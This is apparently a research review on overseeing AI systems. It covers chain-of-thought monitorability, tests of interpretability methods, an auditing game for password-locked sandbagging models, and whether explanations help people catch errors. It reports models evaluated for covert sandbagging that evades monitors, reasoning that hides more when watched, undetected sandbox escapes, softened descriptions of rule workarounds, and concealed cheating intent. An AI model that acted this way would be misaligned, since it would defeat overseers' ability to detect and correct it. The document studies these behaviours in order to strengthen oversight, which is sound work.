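The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad cases and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it never clears a harmless case, and one that flags each case at random with a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25.

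The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't account for how rare misconduct is, so a company deciding how many staff it needs to review alarms has to look at the two rates separately.

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors did much better when they could see a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length and get similar ability with better monitoring, though it would pay more for computing. The study also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time.

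Google DeepMind proposed a simpler measure two months earlier. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade the text on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored high on difficult tasks. But a false justification could also score high on both if it were clear and complete, because neither scale compares the text with what influenced the model. The measure shows whether a model's reasoning is readable by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend combining it with tests against models trying to avoid detection.

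### Astra writes less down

By these measures, the outlook was fairly good until 2026. As late as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. OpenAI calls the ability to follow such instructions controllability, and tests it with harmless requests, such as using only lower-case letters, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be good at disguising its intentions.

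OpenAI released Astra six months later and reported a substantial fall in monitorability. UK AISI tested the model before its release and also found large changes:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the reasoning that the model followed (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
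| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The minutes are an estimate of how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data.

In OpenAI's tests that put no pressure on the models to hide anything, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. In a few tests, what Astra wrote was also less revealing than what Sol wrote. For example, when Astra got around a rule in a coding task, it tended to describe the workaround in milder terms than Sol did.

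Comparing the models at equal length shows whether the writing has become less candid. A company that wants to know how well its monitor will work should instead compare them at equal effort, because customers choose a model's effort level rather than its word count. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test.

Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this difference reflected a real improvement, as with the health questions. In another test, where both models had to smuggle out confidential figures, monitors did better on Astra only because it was worse at hiding them. But Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor was given everything.

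OpenAI also told the models to misbehave and conceal it. In one case, it instructed them to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being noticed. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of the answers that Sol had deliberately got wrong, but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch covert sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms and hides it. Sabotage was easier to detect. A monitor built for one set of sabotage tests, which could see both reasoning and actions, caught almost every attempt, although the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to treat these attempts as urgent.

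These tests mostly measured what Astra can do when told to, so they don't show how often it would hide anything without being told to. One warning sign was that, in some tests, Astra revealed less in its reasoning when it had information that a monitor was reading it, even without any instruction to hide.

The most direct test of the scratch-paper argument supported it. OpenAI gave the models maths problems that Astra could solve only with written work, and told them to solve the problems secretly while doing a programming job. The monitor detected Astra's attempts every time. A model that needs to write still seems unable to hide what it is writing about. But this protects people only from misconduct that requires writing, and Astra's maths results suggest that models can do a growing range of tasks without it.

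OpenAI released the model anyway, because its other tests showed Astra respecting security and safety limits more often than Sol. However, Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo thought the low rate of misbehaviour in its own tests was not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

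### UK AISI's trend data

UK AISI's study of 2 December 2026, by Taylor and colleagues, compares several generations of models. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the comparison got beyond about 6 minutes. September's estimate for Astra was lower, at 30.9 minutes, but both figures are several times the previous best.

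Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicitly instructed models and has no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

Another test measured how well monitors work when they cannot see a model's reasoning. Models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The rate for a model from an unnamed developer was 32 per cent.

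The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The figure therefore measures ability under favourable conditions and is weak evidence of how often customers' agents will escape.

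Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 also solves more problems without writing down its reasoning than its predecessors did. Two rival companies have seen the same change, so the cause is unlikely to be a single decision at OpenAI.

Companies often give customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. When UK AISI tested Astra through the ordinary user interface, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, so a business that uses Astra may have much less to monitor than OpenAI does. The original reasoning was generally understandable but compressed, and it contained more unclear phrases than earlier models' reasoning did.

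### Why reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI doesn't fully know why Astra is harder to monitor. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a press report that a new technique for improving the model may have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and says it didn't intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in the model's architecture don't explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or punish the content of the reasoning. Controllability did rise during reinforcement learning, more than it had with earlier models.

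In November, a team at OpenAI that included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, studied what affects the monitorability of written reasoning across the whole process of building a model (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). They found that models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes in architecture. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

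This makes the reassuring result from December 2025 a less useful guide to the future. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can control its reasoning may still reveal what it is doing. But if better text prediction itself reduces the need to write things down, developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving the reasoning alone during training. Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that neither ability is a perfect stand-in for monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

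### Will reasoning move out of text?

The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's May study disagreed about whether developers will adopt latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal activations from one step to the next instead of writing words. Latent reasoning is attractive because a model loses most of the information in its activations when it has to choose a single word. Written reasoning, however, lets developers use what a model has already learned from human writing, and makes its mistakes easier to find and correct. If latent reasoning became the norm, UK AISI expects that one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear.

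Astra suggests that this can happen gradually, without a new architecture. The model still reasons in text but needs to do so less often. In May, Taylor and colleagues had described more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, only one of which was a change of architecture.

The experts also disagreed about whether watching and restricting a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. The results for Astra give some support to both sides. In OpenAI's tests, the model's actions revealed most of the sabotage but almost none of the sandbagging on dangerous knowledge. Someone who never reads an agent's reasoning can still stop it from deleting files, but might not notice a model quietly doing poor safety research.

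### Proposals for keeping reasoning readable

One precaution is to avoid penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. In an OpenAI experiment from early 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave out the intention but often still cheated.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal to reward models for reasoning that monitors can use. The experts in UK AISI's study disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use. A model might learn to produce such reasoning only in situations that resemble its training, and the people relying on it would have trouble detecting this.

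Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in monitorability, because nobody routinely measures many of the properties that oversight depends on. They also recommend designing systems to preserve existing methods and investing in alternatives. Probes and other white-box methods are possible alternatives, but most are not yet mature enough to replace readable reasoning.

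Measuring monitorability would have more effect if a bad result had consequences. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying it is in everyone's interest to agree on shared limits and avoid a race to the bottom. Without shared limits, a company that gave up some performance to keep its model's reasoning readable could lose customers to one that didn't. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the next model has crossed it.

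## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. People tend to believe a heat map (also called a saliency map) when, for example, it traces the outline of a bird in a photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces strikingly similar pictures without using the model.

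Researchers test explanations indirectly. They can run the explanation method on a model that has learned nothing, change what the explanation names, check whether the scores they use to evaluate explanations can detect a wrong one, or build a model with a hidden property they already know. Comparing several explanations isn't enough, because attribution methods often disagree and can share a fault.

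### Comparing with a random network

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new heat map after each step. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a fresh network on them. Such a network can memorise over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but it can only guess the labels of new images. A heat map that stays the same in these tests can't be explaining how the original network connected images with labels.

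Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced images that barely changed even when every weight was random. A hospital using this method to find out why a model misread a scan would get much the same image from an untrained model.

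In the maps from another method, integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, lost almost all connection with those in the original map as soon as the top layers changed. Anyone who judged the maps by eye could have missed this.

The randomisation test is better at raising doubts than at confirming that a method works. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues point out that a heat map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it is different every time. Failing isn't conclusive either. When they covered parts of an image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation, which fails the test, predicted the effect on the output much better than plain gradients did. One reason for the conflict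 is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake stays irrelevant however the top layers change, and a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict what was in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 10,000 spots and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false match, about 500 will match by chance, even in a dead fish.

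*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Its first example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but it may not rule out the probe's result, because the probe may really be detecting sentiment. Even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", so a probe can pick up the sentiment from the words themselves. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network has learned about sentiment.

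The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* copies with random weights, then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

By convention, a *p* below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference. With 100 random copies, *p* falls below 0.05 only if at most four of them do as well as the trained network, since 5/101 is just under 0.05.

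Comparison with random copies changed the results of three standard experiments. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not clearly beat probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. The model had learned some geography, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

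Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of them. Another language model described what each feature responded to, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted the feature's activity. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The features differed in ways the average score did not reflect. Those from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

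*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting specific concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In one version, training could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so that version could still learn something. The experiment is good evidence that these scores can't validate an autoencoder's features, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

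The value of a comparison depends on the null case, an example in which there should be nothing to find. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It accepts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from these comparison networks. The study rejects the easier option of shuffling a concept's values across space, because shuffling destroys all smoothness and any smooth concept would therefore pass, whether or not the network had learned it.

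### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes beyond random comparisons and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers would state what behaviour they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would then report how much the explanation varies with the data and their analytical choices. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

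That variation can be large. A circuit is a set of connected parts in a network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared defensible ways of finding circuits and checked which band of layers each one identified as mainly responsible. With circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs of analyses disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits, so the analyses did contain some information. But a researcher who published only one analysis would not show readers how easily the result could have been different.

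The extra work is manageable in many cases. Random comparisons for a finished model need no retraining, and some take no more computation than running the model once. The paper exempts exploratory research, which aims to come up with hypotheses.

### Changing what the explanation names

An explanation also implies predictions. If high debts caused a refusal, lower debts should lead to approval. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rhyme changed. This was evidence that the feature had helped cause the original rhyme, which a probe or a heat map can't provide by itself.

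An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose two parts of the lender's network each detect heavy debts, and the network refuses the loan if either part is active. A researcher who switches off only the first part still sees a refusal and may conclude that this part does nothing. Another researcher, who switches off only the second, also sees a refusal and may conclude that the first is the whole mechanism. Forcing each part on in turn for an applicant without debts would resolve this, because either one would trigger a refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a case like this and warns that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

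The usual intervention for heat maps is the deletion test, in which a program removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how quickly the model's score for its answer falls. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. In the deletion test, the program has to replace each removed pixel with something, such as black, grey or random noise, called the baseline. A picture of a dog covered in black squares may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score could fall because the image is strange, even if the covered pixels were unimportant. Tables of data have the same problem, since setting an applicant's income to zero while leaving a large mortgage in place creates a borrower unlike any in the training data.

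The choice of baseline also affects which method appears to be best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that this happens even with linear models. Take a risk score that adds up two weighted inputs:

| Input | Value | Weight | Change in score when the value becomes 0 | Average change when a random amount from 0 to 1 is added |
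|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, in tens of thousands of pounds | 4 | 2 | −8 | +1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 5 | −5 | +2.5 |

When the baseline is zero, debts matter more than missed payments, and methods that multiply each weight by its input value score higher. Using random noise as the baseline makes missed payments matter more, so methods that report only the weights score higher. Both rankings are valid because the two baselines test different things about the same model, but a developer can choose the baseline that makes a preferred method win.

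The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but this was because methods earned 80 per cent of their score while the images were still very unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues tried several existing baselines, but none both removed information well and kept the images realistic. They designed a new baseline, an artificial image that leaves the model's second-to-last layer close to zero, which improves the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

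Interventions also need a null case. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether they could use autoencoder features to edit specific facts in a language model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A successful edit shows that changing those activations affects the output, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

### Checking the scoring method

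Researchers often describe a neuron in words and then score the description against the inputs that activate the neuron. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ask whether these scores can be trusted. They begin with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
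|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the explanation, so "animal" gets a perfect score despite being too broad. Precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron, so "dog" gets a perfect score despite being too narrow. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these, so only the correct explanation gets a perfect score.

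The researchers turned this into two tests. In one, they randomly deleted half of a neuron's correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other, they added wrong labels at random until the total number of labels doubled, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of the neurons in each version of the tests, which covered real and simulated neurons.

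Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when the researchers added wrong labels. This is a serious problem because a very common check measures only recall. In that check, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the explanation fits them.

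Accuracy, the share of inputs that an explanation classifies correctly, fell for only 24 per cent of real neurons when half the labels were removed. Most of the neurons for which it did not fall are rarely active. If a neuron responds to 10 texts out of 10,000, an explanation that misses five of them still classifies 99.95 per cent of the texts correctly, but its overlap score drops from 1 to 0.5.

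The result also depends on how researchers pick the examples. Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed when half the examples came from the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues list Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet among the studies that sampled this way. The features from that study may still be real, and an intervention supports the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but high scores from this kind of sampling are weak evidence that a description isn't too broad.

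Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, because the metrics measure only whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the output. For example, a neuron could respond perfectly to pets and have no influence on the model's answers.

### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing an explanation method on a model they already understand. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, ran LIME on a decision tree whose rules they could read. The tree identified which of 12 medieval copyists had written a passage of the Avila Bible, using measurements such as the size of the margins. LIME's explanation agreed with the tree's rules when LIME used the original measurements. When the researchers replaced three measurements with a meaningless value, LIME got the direction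 of some effects wrong. Its own measure of fit still rose from 0.13 to 0.39, so a user who relied on that measure would have chosen the wrong explanation.

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 known directions in artificial activations and tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth found 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones, so sparse autoencoders would be least effective for an auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

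The hint experiment on written reasoning and the auditing game for natural language autoencoders also relied on planted answers. In December 2025, AISI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues, which describes a broader contest covering ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A red team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

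One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks. In a list of objects that included five trombones, it counted 11 musical instruments when given the password and eight without it. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only in hacking exercises. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms.

After 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified one model correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and declared that Cedar was the only one fit for release. In a second phase it could also train the models, and it got two out of five right, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. The ten methods performed as follows:

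| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and made harmless models look suspicious |
| Prompts meant to improve performance | Unreliable, because harmless models improved too |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | Unreliable |
| Probes for deception | Detected Cedar, but harmless habits set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as the deception probes |
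| Adding noise to the model* | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have helped |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, with some false alarms |
| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on selective sandbagging |
| Training the model not to refuse | No effect on the sandbaggers |

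\* The researchers tried these only after the game, when they knew the answers.

Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method, raising Oak's score in the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. The blue team ran out of time to try it during the game. The training also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Developers who only want to know a model's best performance don't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging before a test.

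The probes might have helped more if the blue team had trusted them. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, but the team couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else. For Oak, the researchers checked the probe by telling Oak to do badly on purpose. Its scores didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe.

Planted answers may differ from the problems auditors will meet in practice. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that started sandbagging without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist the training that worked so well here. The difficulty also depends on the red team's models. In a practice game with simpler ones, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The games can't provide error rates for any of the methods,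 because they involved only ten models in all and a single blue team.

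## Do explanations help people notice when a system is wrong?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be useless for oversight if its reader misses the model's errors. Suppose the lender's system refuses an applicant because it retrieved an old salary figure, and accurately gives the reason as "income too low". A loan officer might check the payslip, or find the reason convincing and confirm the refusal. Researchers have studied similar situations with members of the public, data scientists and doctors. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments measure different things.

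### Understanding, trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, and trust by asking how much confidence they have in it. Neither shows what people do with its advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four cases by comparing a person's first decision with the one they make after seeing the advice:

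| First decision | Advice | Person keeps first decision | Person follows advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | under-reliance | correct reliance |

If the person and the system agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

A loan officer could understand every rule in a scorecard and still overlook an out-of-date salary. Trusting the system more doesn't necessarily help people notice errors either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted a system more accepted its correct advice more often but kept their own correct decisions less often. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

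### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 online workers to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

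The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. Their reported confidence in the model was slightly higher, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than that of people who used the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. But they didn't follow their model's predictions any more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were.

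The experiment also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights were no worse at correcting the mistake than those who didn't. In the fourth, 800 people skipped that step, and those who saw the weights again did worse. The difference was not significant among people who received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights was therefore harmful only under some conditions. These are strong results for one simple model and one task,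 but they don't show that readable models generally make people worse at finding errors.

### Data scientists and clinicians

Experts also miss errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted incomes, along with charts explaining it, and prepared six problems for them to find. For one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

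Even with the charts, participants found an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the task without charts, so the study can't show whether the charts made people more or less likely to find problems.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it about as ready for use as the others did. People also read the curves of an additive model more accurately than SHAP charts, and with less mental effort.

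The clearest test with clinicians is a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. They then received predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones, and about half also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

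| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a reason to doubt the model. The heat maps reduced the model's harm by an estimated 2.3 points, with a plausible range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have cancelled out the harm.

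The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment in which heat maps added little. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but the further gain was not significant.

Some trials with positive results can't show whether explanations help people notice errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

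### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart but may also be more persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

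| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but this is too strong for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. Arguments for and against an answer were the most promising, because they raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6 points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that drop could easily be due to chance.

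Professionals may be better able to use such explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while others received a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis.

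Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists becoming better at judging the advice, but their figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis, which sometimes included a brief explanation.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 per cent of cases instead of 75. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared only cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong. The list of five diagnoses was the least helpful. Radiologists often followed its first suggestion even when it was wrong, so listing alternatives does not replace giving an argument against the answer.

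### What the meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide their work.

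Two years later, the same researchers found a more favourable result for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People generally did better with AI than alone, and the improvement was larger when the AI gave an explanation. However, the studies differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger improvement.

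Even if explanations improved people's overall accuracy, that wouldn't mean people caught more errors. Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Without explanations, people accept 63 of the right answers and reject 5 of the wrong ones, so 68 of their judgements are correct. With persuasive explanations, they accept 81 of the right answers but reject only 1 of the wrong ones. Their correct judgements rise to 82, but the errors they miss also rise, from 5 to 9. To find out whether explanations help with oversight, researchers have to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

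Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the true effect could be zero.

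None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so the idea that it is the cause is promising but unproven. Feedback would also be hard to provide at the lender, where the right answers become known late or not at all.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Too much information can distract people from the case in front of them. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and estimating prices. The warning about unusual apartments in the fourth experiment also fits this account, because it drew people's attention back to the bathrooms.

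Kaur and colleagues argue in *Sensible AI* that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one. This tendency, rather than overload, could explain why a data scientist would accept a suspicious spike at age 38. A tool's reputation can also make it more persuasive. One participant in the 2020 study reasoned that because SHAP was publicly available, it "must be doing something right".

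Checking also takes effort, and an explanation can make it seem unnecessary. In an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people without special training judged factual claims with help from an AI system and could easily open the evidence behind its answers. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment. Easy access to the evidence may be part of the reason.

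### When explanations do help

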